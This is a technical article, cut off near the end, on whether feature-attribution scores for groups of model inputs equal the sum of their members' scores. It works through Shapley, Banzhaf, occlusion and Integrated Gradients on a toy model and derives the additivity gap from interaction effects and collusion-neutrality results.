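# Do Group Scores Add Up? Consistency Tests for Feature-Attribution Methods

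## Feature attribution and what it means for group scores to add up

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes many inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a loan application, and returns a number, such as a probability or a price. An attribution method gives each input an attribution score, which is positive if the method credits the input with raising that number and negative if it credits the input with lowering it. A doctor might use these scores to see which part of a scan led to a model's diagnosis, and an engineer might use them to check whether a model relies on inputs it shouldn't.

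Often the interesting unit is larger than one input: a whole word, a region of the image, all the columns that describe a person's job. There are two ways to score it. One can add up the scores of its members, or one can rerun the method with the whole group treated as a single input. The two results can differ, and can even have opposite signs. A model with three inputs is enough to show this:

$$v = -3.5\,x_1 + 6\,x_1 x_2 x_3$$

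Each input equals 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. On its own, $x_1$ lowers the output by 3.5. The other two inputs have no effect unless all three are present, in which case the product term adds 6 and the output is 2.5.

### Masking and the value function

All attribution scores rest on a comparison between an input that is there and one that is not. In the toy model absence is simple, because the input becomes 0. Most real models cannot run with a gap in their inputs, so something has to fill it. Masking means replacing an input by a stand-in so that it counts as absent. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the common forms of masking as one formula. If $S$ is the set of inputs that stay, and $\bar S$ the rest, the output with only $S$ present is

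$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\right],$$

an average of the model's output over some distribution $q$ of stand-in values. The choice of $q$ is where methods part ways:

- A baseline is one fixed stand-in for each input, such as a black pixel or a zero.
- Marginal masking draws the stand-ins from the data without regard to the inputs that stay. If the model prices houses, it may pair a floor area of 30 square metres with nine rooms.
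- Conditional masking draws only stand-ins that fit the inputs that stay, so a small flat keeps a plausible number of rooms.

Lin and colleagues note that the first two are common because they are simple to estimate. Some researchers consider the conditional form more informative, but estimating it is harder and more prone to error. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), marginal and conditional masking agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, and otherwise give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

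Once the masking rule is fixed, most methods need only the value function $v(S)$, which is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present minus its output when all inputs are masked. The empty set therefore has value 0. The toy model has eight possible sets of inputs. Every set that contains $x_1$ but not both of the other inputs has value $-3.5$, the full set has value 2.5, and every set without $x_1$ has value 0.

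Those numbers depend on the baseline. Suppose the stand-in for $x_1$ were 1 instead of 0. Masking $x_1$ would then change nothing, so its score would be zero under any of the methods below, and the Shapley values would be $(0, 3, 3)$. They would sum to 6, the difference between the prediction and the fully masked output, which would now be $-3.5$. The model and the prediction would be the same as before, but "absent" would mean something different. The rest of the example keeps the baseline at 0.

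### Four ways to score an input

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the output. Imagine that the inputs enter one at a time, in random order. An input's score is the change in $v$ at the moment it enters, averaged over all orders. With $N$ for the set of all inputs and $n$ for their number, the same average written over sets is

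$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Three inputs can enter in six orders. In four of them, $x_1$ enters before another input and changes the output by $-3.5$. In the other two, it enters last and raises the output from 0 to 2.5. The average is $(4 \times -3.5 + 2 \times 2.5)/6 = -1.5$. For $x_2$, the change is 6 in the two orders where it enters last and 0 in the other four, which averages to 2. The same holds for $x_3$. Shapley values reached most users of machine learning through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework that Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

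The Banzhaf value looks at the same changes but gives every set of other inputs the same weight, where the Shapley value gives weight according to the size of the set:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The feature $x_1$ can join four sets. The change is $-3.5$ for three of them and 2.5 for the fourth, so its score, the average change, is $-2$. For $x_2$ and $x_3$, the change is 6 for one set and 0 for the other three, so each gets 1.5.

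Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, is the simplest of the four. It removes one input from the complete set and records the drop:

$$\gamma_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Removing $x_1$ lowers the output from 2.5 to 0, a drop of 2.5. Removing either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone lowers it to $-3.5$, a drop of 6.

Integrated Gradients works differently. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it for neural networks, where one can cheaply compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input moves a little. Instead of switching inputs on and off, the method moves all of them together in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to their actual values $x$, and adds up each input's gradient on the way:

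$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

This needs a model that makes sense for input values between 0 and 1, and the toy formula does. At the point where all inputs equal $\alpha$, the gradient for $x_1$ is $-3.5 + 6\alpha^2$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is $-3.5 + 2 = -1.5$. For $x_2$ and $x_3$, the gradient is $6\alpha^2$ and the integral is 2.

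| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf value | −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 14.5 |

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree in this example, but they do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where the function is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to the first input, because that input sets the minimum all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

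The disagreement over $x_1$ is starker, since occlusion gives it a positive score and the other three methods give it a negative one. Neither sign is an error, because removing $x_1$ lowers the output when the other two inputs are present, but adding it lowers the output in most other combinations. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, compared scores of this kind and found that only occlusion guarantees a sign that matches the effect of removing the input from the complete set. The Shapley and Banzhaf values also average over many other combinations, so they can have the opposite sign.

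### Why people group inputs

Models seldom work with the same units people think in. A language model reads text as tokens, many of which are fragments of words, while a reader wants to know about whole words. An image classifier may take in 65,000 pixels, none of which means much alone, so image explanations usually work with patches of neighbouring pixels. In tabular data, programmers often replace a category such as marital status with several columns, one for each possible answer, that hold a 1 or a 0. A reader would usually want one explanation for marital status rather than a separate one for each column.

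Correlated inputs are another reason to group features. According to *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021), when several inputs carry much the same information, their joint contribution spreads over all of them, and an important factor can show up as a row of small scores. Grouping the inputs makes the factor visible again. The paper suggests forming groups either by this kind of dependence or by meaning. In a model of house prices, for example, a group might hold everything about the location, or all the luxury amenities. The paper adds that there is no gold standard for grouping, and that explaining the same prediction under several groupings can be informative.

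Grouping also reduces computation. The Shapley formula for one of $n$ inputs has $2^{n-1}$ terms, so each additional input doubles that number. Jullum and colleagues calculate that going from 50 inputs to 5 groups reduces the number of terms by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. For many models, an exact calculation is feasible only after grouping. But grouping loses detail, since a strong input can go unnoticed in a group of weak ones.

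### Sum score, merged score and group additivity

Take a group $G$ of inputs. Its sum score is the total of the scores that its members receive when the method scores each separately:

$$\text{sum}(G) = \sum_{i \in G} \phi_i.$$

The merged score of a group $G$ is the score it receives when the method runs again with $G$ as one input, whose members are always present or absent together. The model and the masking stay the same, but combinations that contain only part of $G$ drop out of the calculation. The inputs outside $G$ stay separate. In groupShapley, by contrast, every input belongs to some group, and the calculation treats each group as one unit. When there are several groups, this is a different calculation and can give $G$ a different score.

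A method has group additivity if the merged score equals the sum score for every group in every model. The two scores can be equal for one group in one model but differ for another group or model.

Under the Shapley value, the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ has a sum score of $-1.5 + 2 = 0.5$. The merged score treats the pair as one unit, so there are only two units, the pair and $x_3$, and two orders in which they can enter. The pair changes the output from 0 to $-3.5$ if it enters first and from 0 to 2.5 if it enters second, so its merged score is the average, $-0.5$.

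The pair appears to have raised the output if we add the individual scores, but to have lowered it if we merge the features first. Both calculations use the Shapley value correctly, on the same prediction with the same baseline. The additivity gap, defined as the sum score minus the merged score, is 1. Merging shifts that 1 to $x_3$, which is not in the pair. Its score rises from 2 to 3 because the rule now splits the shared 6 between two units instead of three.

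The two scores have opposite signs only when the gap between them is large compared with the scores. For the pair $\{x_2, x_3\}$, the sum score is 4 and the merged score is 3, again a gap of 1, and most users would draw the same conclusion from either number. Studies that test many groups therefore report both how often the signs agree and how closely the sizes match.

The effect also appears on real data. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, trained a random forest on US census data with four categorical variables and scored each variable both by summing its indicator columns and by merging them. Across 5,000 people, the two methods ranked the variables differently in 10% of cases. They consider summing simply false. Naudot and colleagues are more guarded, arguing that merging creates a new game, so scores obtained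 under different groupings "are not directly comparable". If they are right, a gap between the two scores doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong, but a user cannot substitute one for the other.

### Three properties with similar names

Many theorems show that Shapley values are "additive" or "consistent", but these terms refer to properties that don't guarantee that group scores add up. Shapley values have all three of the properties described here, yet the pair above still gets 0.5 one way and $-0.5$ the other.

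Efficiency means that the scores of all inputs sum to the output minus the baseline output. Writers on gradient methods call this completeness, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. It gives the scores a scale. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". In the example, efficiency holds both before the merge, when $-1.5 + 2 + 2 = 2.5$, and after it, when $-0.5 + 3 = 2.5$. But efficiency fixes only the total within each run, so the pair's share can change. It guarantees agreement only for the group of all inputs.

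For these four methods, efficiency is necessary but not sufficient for group additivity to hold for every group. If all the inputs are merged into one, each method gives that single unit the whole 2.5. A method whose separate scores do not total 2.5 therefore fails group additivity for the largest possible group, and the table shows that the Banzhaf value and occlusion both fail in this way.

Shapley's additivity axiom concerns the sum of two models. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, states that if a game is the sum of two games, each player's score in it is the sum of that player's scores in the two. Other texts, including the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, call this linearity. The toy model is such a sum. Its first term alone gives the scores $(-3.5, 0, 0)$ and its second term alone gives $(2, 2, 2)$, which add up to $(-1.5,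 2, 2)$. When a system averages the predictions of several models, the axiom lets one average their explanations too. But it assumes that the list of inputs stays the same, so it doesn't cover merging two inputs into one.

"Additive" has yet another use, which is probably the most misleading. Lundberg and Lee define an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation is a simple linear model,

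$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if not. This looks like a licence to add up the scores of any group. For the toy model the Shapley values give $g = -1.5z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, which matches the true output when everything is present and when everything is absent. With only $x_1$ and $x_2$ present, $g$ gives 0.5, and the model's actual output is $-3.5$. The additivity belongs to the explanation, and local accuracy ties the explanation to the model only at the complete input.

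In the SHAP literature, consistency means that if a model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other inputs are present, that input's score should not fall. If the 6 in the toy model becomes a 9, for example, the Shapley value of $x_2$ rises from 2 to 3, as it should. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows that the Saabas method, an earlier technique for decision trees, lacks this property. Here too the model varies while the inputs stay fixed, which is the reverse of a test of group additivity.

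Lundberg and Lee argued that, among additive methods, only Shapley values satisfy consistency, local accuracy and missingness, which requires an absent input to score zero. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) shows that another method can also meet these three conditions. A rule that removes the inputs in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output meets all three, yet it can give two interchangeable inputs scores of 2 and 1. Uniqueness therefore also requires symmetry, which means that inputs that contribute equally must score equally.

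## Why a merged group's score differs from the sum

The gap of 1 for the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ comes entirely from the 6 that the pair shares with $x_3$. Before the merge, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get 2 of that 6, for a total of 4, but after the merge the pair gets only 3. The $-3.5$ that $x_1$ contributes by itself is the same in both scores.

The same bookkeeping works for any model, once one has broken its output into parts that each belong to a definite set of inputs.

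### Interaction effects

The interaction effect $I(T)$ is the part of the output that appears only when all inputs in the set $T$ are present. One finds it by starting with the smallest sets. For a single input, it is simply the value of that input alone, $I(\{i\}) = v(\{i\})$. For two inputs, it is whatever the pair adds beyond what each adds alone:

$$I(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}).$$

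For a larger set, one subtracts the effects of all the smaller sets inside it:

$$I(T) = v(T) - \sum_{L \subsetneq T} I(L).$$

Moving the sum to the other side gives

$$v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} I(L),$$

where the empty set contributes nothing. Any value function is therefore a sum of interaction effects. The argument assumes nothing about the model, and because each step leaves only one possible value for the next effect, the decomposition is unique. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, rely on the general theorem behind this, the inclusion-exclusion principle. It also gives each effect directly from the values:

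$$I(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

In the toy model, $I(\{x_1\}) = -3.5$, and the other two inputs have no effect alone. The pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ has value $-3.5$, all of it due to $x_1$, so its interaction effect is 0. The other two pairs also have interaction effects of 0. All three inputs together have value 2.5, and subtracting the effect of $x_1$ gives $I(\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}) = 2.5 - (-3.5) = 6$. The two nonzero effects correspond to the two terms of the formula that defines the model. We have no such formula for a neural network, but the values $v(S)$ still determine the effects.

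Several fields arrived at this decomposition separately. Game theorists call $I(T)$ the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call it the Möbius transform. Statisticians have functional ANOVA, which writes a function as a sum of main effects and interactions. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that for a single prediction, the ANOVA effects and the Möbius transform are equal, provided both use the same masking.

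*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) describes a model that treats "raining cats and dogs" as heavy rain. If the model responds to the idiom as a whole, masking any one of the four words removes that response, so the effect belongs to the four words together. The individual words may also have their own effects.

A model with $n$ inputs has $2^n - 1$ interaction effects. For 20 inputs that is more than a million, too many to read. Attribution methods compress these effects to $n$ numbers, and they differ in how much of each effect they credit to each input.

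### Deriving the gap for the Shapley value

Suppose first that a model has only one interaction effect, $I(T)$. The inputs enter in random order. Nothing happens until the last member of $T$ arrives, and then the output changes by $I(T)$. Each member is equally likely to be the last, so each receives $I(T)/|T|$ on average. Inputs outside $T$ never change the output and receive nothing. A real model is a sum of many such terms, and Shapley's additivity axiom allows one to score them separately and add the results:

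$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) advise readers new to the Shapley value to wait for this form of it, which they find more intuitive than the usual definition. It reproduces the toy scores, giving the first input $-3.5 + 6/3 = -1.5$ and the others $6/3 = 2$ each. The equal split is particular to the Shapley value. Zheng and colleagues prove that under the Banzhaf value, each member of $T$ instead receives $I(T)/2^{|T|-1}$.

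Now take a group $G$ and an interaction $T$ that has $a$ members inside the group and $b$ outside, with $a$ at least 1. When the method scores every input separately, $a + b$ inputs share $I(T)$ equally. The members of $G$ hold $a$ of those shares, so the sum score contains

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\, I(T).$$

When the method treats $G$ as one unit, all its members enter at the same moment. The effect $I(T)$ then appears as soon as that unit and the $b$ outsiders are all present. These are $b + 1$ units, and each is equally likely to be the last to arrive. The merged score therefore contains

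$$\frac{1}{b+1}\, I(T).$$

The merged group's share of the interaction no longer depends on how many members it contributes. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2018) interpret this politically in *The Shapley Group Value*. If a bill needs every vote in a chamber to pass, a party with many seats has no more power than an independent member, since either can block the bill.

An interaction with no members in the group contributes to neither score. For all others, the difference between the two weights is

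$$\frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{1}{b+1} = \frac{a(b+1) - (a+b)}{(a+b)(b+1)} = \frac{b(a-1)}{(a+b)(b+1)}.$$

Adding up over all interactions that touch the group gives the additivity gap:

$$\text{gap}(G) = \text{sum}(G) - \text{merged}(G) = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset} I(T)\, \frac{b(a-1)}{(a+b)(b+1)}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ vary between interactions because one counts the members of each $T$ that are in the group and the other counts those that are not.

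Both weights in the formula appear in the game-theoretic literature. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, compare several ways to extend a score from individuals to groups. For an interaction of size $t$ with $q$ members in the group, they obtain a weight of $q/t$ for the sum of Shapley values and $1/(t-q+1)$ for the merged group's value. These are the two weights above, with $t = a + b$ and $q = a$. For example, if an interaction has five inputs and three are in the group, the weights are $3/5$ and $1/3$. They differ by $4/15$, which matches the gap formula's $2 \times 2/(5 \times 3)$.

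Decision trees offer a less direct check. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, derive Shapley values for a single path through a tree, first for separate inputs and then for groups. Suppose a path outputs 1 and applies only when $x_1$ has its actual value and $x_2$ and $x_3$ have their baseline values. Their formulas give $1/3$ to $x_1$ and $-1/6$ to each of the other two. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ merge, the group gets $-1/2$, while their separate scores sum to $-1/3$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ merge instead, the path can never apply, because it requires $x_1$ at its actual value and $x_2$ at its baseline, and merged inputs switch together. The group then gets 0, while the separate scores sum to $1/6$. The gap is $1/6$ in both cases. The gap formula also gives $1/6$ for either pair, since this path has a three-way interaction effect of 1, although Laberge and Pequignot's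 proof doesn't use interaction effects.

Zheng and colleagues also study a "conflict" between a group's score and its members' scores. Their conflict term is a different quantity from this gap because they build the group's score only from interactions that contain the whole group.

### Which interactions cause a gap

The factor $b(a-1)$ is zero if $b = 0$ or $a = 1$. An interaction therefore matters only if it has at least two members inside the group and at least one outside. The share of $I(T)$ that ends up in the gap is:

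| Members inside the group ($a$) | $b = 0$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ | $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/20 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 4/15 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 9/28 |

The column for $b = 0$ covers interactions that lie wholly inside the group. Both scores count these in full, however strong they are. In the weather example, the idiom adds nothing to the gap if the group contains all four of its words. If the group contains only "raining" and "cats", one sixth of the idiom's effect goes into the gap. With three of the four words, the share is a quarter.

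Pairwise interactions never cause a gap, because the two inputs are either both in the group, which makes $b = 0$, or on opposite sides of its boundary, which makes $a = 1$. A three-player game that Gevaert and Saeys use as an illustration happens to show this. Players 1, 2 and 3 have values 1, 2 and 4 alone. Players 1 and 2 together have value 3, players 1 and 3 have 5, players 2 and 3 have 7, and all three have 8. The only interaction is an extra 1 between players 2 and 3, so the Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5. If players 1 and 2 merge, they add 3 when they enter first and $8 - 4 = 4$ when they enter second. The average is 3.5, which equals $1 + 2.5$. The other two pairs also match their sums.

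Kępczyński and Skibski make the same point for networks in which a set's value is the total weight of the links among its members. Each link is a pairwise interaction, yet a group's merged score always equals the sum of its members' scores. They count this against both the merged score and the sum. In one of their examples, A and B produce one unit of a good together, and C and D produce another. The groups $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$ both score 1, whether by summing or by merging, but removing A and C destroys both units, while removing A and B destroys only one. A gap of zero between the merged score and the sum is therefore no evidence that a group's members act independently of each other.

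The smallest interaction that can cause a gap has three inputs, two inside the group and one outside, and the gap is then one sixth of the interaction's effect. A model that is a sum of functions of at most two inputs each has no gap for any group, as long as masking uses baselines or marginal draws. Enouen and Liu report that such models often reach the best known accuracy on tabular data, but that simple additive models were much less accurate than ordinary deep networks at classifying birds in photographs. This suggests that image models depend much more on interactions among many inputs. A particular tabular model may still have a gap, because it may contain three-way interactions even if it doesn't need them to be accurate. A decision tree can create interactions among all the inputs tested along a path, so trees with at most two tests on any path cannot produce a gap, but deeper trees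 can.

Large groups are more exposed. For a fixed $a$, the share is largest when $b$ is close to $\sqrt{a}$, and there it is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{a} - 1}{\sqrt{a} + 1}.$$

Suppose an image model responds to a pattern of 110 pixels, and a patch covers 100 of them. Summing the pixels' scores gives the patch $100/110$, or 91%, of the effect. Merging the pixels gives it $1/11$, or 9%, because the patch then counts as one unit alongside ten single pixels. The difference is this extreme because the other ten pixels remain separate. If they were merged into a second patch, each patch would get half.

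The score a group loses in merging goes to the $b$ outsiders. Each outsider's share rises from $1/(a+b)$ to $1/(b+1)$, and these increases add up to the gap.

### Conditions from bargaining theory

Economists studied this gap earlier in work on collusion, which asked when several players who expect to receive their Shapley values gain by merging into one. They gain when the merged score exceeds the sum score, which is a negative gap in the notation used here.

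According to Flores and colleagues, Derks and Tijs proved in 2000 that a group does not lose by merging if every positive interaction either lies wholly inside the group or includes at most one of its members. Interactions of these two kinds have weight zero in the gap formula, so only negative interactions can contribute, and the gap cannot be positive.

Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, gives a condition for whether two players gain by merging. It depends on a third difference of the value function, which measures how an outsider's arrival changes the interaction between the two. As Flores and colleagues state the result, merging raises the players' joint payoff if outsiders always weaken their complementarity and lowers it if outsiders always strengthen it. The initial strength of their complementarity does not matter, which agrees with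 the formula, where two-way interactions have no effect but three-way interactions do. In the toy model, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have no interaction when $x_3$ is absent and an interaction of 6 when it is present. Because $x_3$ strengthens their complementarity, merging lowers their score, as the condition predicts.

### The three pairs of the toy model

The toy model has two non-zero effects, $I(\{x_1\}) = -3.5$ and $I(\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}) = 6$. Any pair contains two of the three variables in the three-way interaction. The sum score includes $2/3$ of this interaction, or 4, and the merged score includes $1/2$, or 3. The effect $I(\{x_1\})$ counts in full toward both scores if the pair contains $x_1$ and toward neither otherwise.

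| Pair | Sum score | Merged score | Gap | Same sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | $-3.5 + 4 = 0.5$ | $-3.5 + 3 = -0.5$ | 1 | no |
| $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | $-3.5 + 4 = 0.5$ | $-3.5 + 3 = -0.5$ | 1 | no |
| $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | 4 | 3 | 1 | yes |

The gap is $6/6 = 1$ for all three pairs, but two of them change sign, so a test using only pairs in this model would give a sign agreement of one third.

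A theorem by Flores and colleagues gives a second way to compute the merged scores. When a new member joins a group, the merged score changes by the sum of two amounts: the newcomer's Shapley value in a game without the group, and a weighted sum of its interaction with the group over the possible sets of other inputs. When $x_2$ joins $x_1$, the first amount is 0 because $x_2$ never changes the output without $x_1$. The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0 without $x_3$ and 6 with it, and the theorem gives these cases weights of $1/3$ and $1/6$, so the second amount is 1. Since $x_1$ scores $-1.5$, the pair's merged score is $-1.5 + 0 + 1 = -0.5$, as in the table.

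The gap, like the scores, depends on the baseline. Fumagalli and colleagues show that for a product of two inputs under baseline masking, the interaction effect is proportional to each input's distance from its baseline. The same algebra applies to a product of three. If the baseline for $x_1$ is $c$ and the other two baselines remain 0, the three-way effect in the toy model is $6(1 - c)$, and every pair has a gap of $1 - c$. With $c = 0.5$, the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ has a sum score of 1.75 and a merged score of 1.25, so the sign reversal disappears. With $c = 1$, the only remaining interaction is between $x_2$ and $x_3$, and no group has a gap. Under conditional masking, correlated inputs can create interaction effects even in a linear model. A report that a method passes or fails on a given model should therefore also state the masking rule.

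### When the sign reverses

The merged score is the sum score minus the gap, so the merged and sum scores have opposite signs exactly when the gap has the same sign as the sum score and is larger in size. Merging $\{x_1, x_2\}$ reverses the sign because the gap of 1 exceeds the sum score of 0.5. Merging $\{x_2, x_3\}$ does not, because the same gap is only a quarter of the sum score. If the gap and the sum score have opposite signs, merging moves the score further from zero, so its sign cannot reverse.

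A reversal also requires effects with opposite signs, because both weights, $a/(a+b)$ and $1/(b+1)$, are positive. If all the interaction effects that involve a group are positive, both scores are positive, and if all are negative, both scores are negative. In the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$, the $-3.5$ and the product term nearly cancel, so a modest change in the weight of one of them is enough to change the sign of the total.

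If we replace the 6 in the toy model with a number $k$, the sum score of $\{x_1, x_2\}$ becomes $-3.5 + 2k/3$, which is positive when $k$ exceeds 5.25. The merged score becomes $-3.5 + k/2$, which is positive when $k$ exceeds 7. The signs therefore disagree only in the narrow window between those two values.

A more general bound follows from the weights. When a group of $m$ inputs merges, each interaction keeps more than $1/m$ of the weight it had in the sum score. Let $P$ be the total of the positive contributions to the sum score and $Q$ the absolute value of the total of the negative ones. The merged score can have the opposite sign from the sum only if the larger of $P$ and $Q$ is less than $m$ times the smaller. For a pair, they must be within a factor of 2, and in the toy model they are 4 and 3.5. For a group of 100 pixels, the factor is 100, so the bound rules out far fewer sign disagreements.

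The difference between a merged group's score and the sum of its members' scores can change a ranking even when no sign changes. Flores and colleagues describe a network of nine people that links two central figures, each with three contacts, through a go-between. A set of people has value 1 if it has at least two members and they are all connected through one another, and 0 otherwise. Each central figure has a Shapley value of $139/360$, and the go-between has $130/360$. Summing these values makes the two central figures the best pair, with 0.77 against 0.75 for a central figure and the go-between. When each pair is merged, the two central figures score 0.50 and the other pair scores 0.67, so the order reverses. The two central figures are worth little as a unit until the go-between is also present.

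### Occlusion and inputs scored alone

The decomposition also explains the behaviour of simpler methods. Under occlusion, removing input $i$ destroys every interaction that contains it, so

$$\gamma_i = \sum_{T \ni i} I(T).$$

Each member of an interaction gets the whole effect instead of a share. If an interaction has $a$ members in the group, the sum score counts it $a$ times. The merged score removes the group in one step and counts it once. The gap is therefore

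$$\text{gap}(G) = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset} (a - 1)\, I(T).$$

Unlike the Shapley gap, this has no factor of $b$. Any interaction with two or more members in the group contributes, including pairwise interactions and those wholly inside the group. In the toy model, the single scores are 2.5, 6 and 6:

| Pair | Sum of occlusion scores | Merged score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
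| $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Removing either member of the pair eliminates the three-way effect of 6, so the sum of their scores counts that loss twice. For all three inputs together, the sum counts it three times, which is why the occlusion scores in the earlier table add up to 14.5 when the true difference in output is 2.5. The sums have the same sign as the true effects, but for the first two pairs the sum is more than three times the true effect.

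The opposite extreme is to score each input alone, by adding it to a fully masked input and recording the change. The score is then just $v(\{i\}) = I(\{i\})$. Summing these scores leaves out all interactions. The merged score is $v(G)$, which includes every interaction that lies wholly inside the group. The gap is

$$\text{gap}(G) = -\sum_{T \subseteq G,\ |T| \geq 2} I(T).$$

These are exactly the interactions that cause no gap under the Shapley value. Under this rule, the toy model's single scores are $-3.5$, 0 and 0. Each pair's sum score matches its merged score, because no interaction fits inside a pair. The group of all three inputs, however, has a sum score of $-3.5$ and a merged score of 2.5. A test restricted to pairs would find no gap and miss this sign reversal.

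Fumagalli and colleagues arrange the three rules on one scale. They call the score of an input alone its pure effect, the Shapley value a partial effect and occlusion a full effect, according to how much of the higher-order interactions each takes in. The weights that an interaction receives in a group's score make the differences explicit:

| Rule | Weight in the sum score | Weight in the merged score | Interactions that cause a gap |
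|---|---|---|---|
| Input alone | 1 if $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, otherwise 0 | 1 if $b = 0$, otherwise 0 | two or more members inside, none outside |
| Shapley value | $a/(a+b)$ | $1/(b+1)$ | two or more inside, at least one outside |
| Occlusion | $a$ | 1 | two or more inside, any number outside |

The rules can give very different scores to redundant inputs. Kępczyński and Skibski mention a game with two players in which either one alone has value 1 and both together also have value 1. The interaction effect is $-1$, since the second player adds nothing to the first. Two copies of the same measurement might behave this way in a model. Scored alone, each input gets 1, and the sum of 2 is twice the merged score. Under occlusion, each gets 0 because the other copy is still present, so the sum is 0 even though removing both lowers the value by 1. The Shapley value gives each input one half, and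 the sum of 1 equals the merged score.

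## Which methods add up by construction, and what they give up

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and occlusion all leave a gap for some groups. A short calculation shows why no method of this kind can divide interactions in a way that always avoids a gap.

Take the product term of the toy model on its own, $6x_1x_2x_3$, and suppose that a scoring rule meets two conditions. When a product has only two inputs, the rule splits it equally between them. When two inputs merge, the merged unit gets exactly what the two received separately. Merging $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves a product of two units, the pair and $x_3$, so the pair gets 3. The same reasoning applies to every pair:

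$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 3, \qquad \phi_1 + \phi_3 = 3, \qquad \phi_2 + \phi_3 = 3.$$

Adding the three equations counts each input's score twice, so the three scores total 4.5, but the output is 6. A rule that meets both conditions therefore violates efficiency.

### The general theorem

The second condition, which game theorists call collusion neutrality, is that two players who agree to act as one cannot change their combined payoff. Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, studied two such agreements in voting games: a proxy agreement, in which one player acts for both, and an association, in which either player brings in the other. Haller found that a proxy agreement lowers the pair's combined Shapley value in some weighted majority votes, and that an association lowers it in some one-person-one-vote games with a high quorum. Neither agreement ever changed the pair's combined Banzhaf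 value.

van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proved that no rule has efficiency, collusion neutrality and the null player property together. The null player property means that an input scores zero if it never changes the value, whatever else is present. The theorem covers rules that compute scores from the value function alone and that must work for every value function. It also needs at least three players, since with only two the Shapley value has all three properties. For a narrower class of models the conflict can disappear. The Shapley value has no gap, for example, when a model contains only pairwise interactions.

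Cho and Ju (2016), in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, derive the equal split in the opening calculation from the other three properties, so it isn't an extra assumption. With three inputs, they compare the products $6x_1x_2$, $6x_1x_3$ and $6x_1x_2x_3$. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ form an association, all three products become the same game, worth 6 when $x_1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are present. By neutrality, $x_2$ and $x_3$ must have had the same combined score in all three products.

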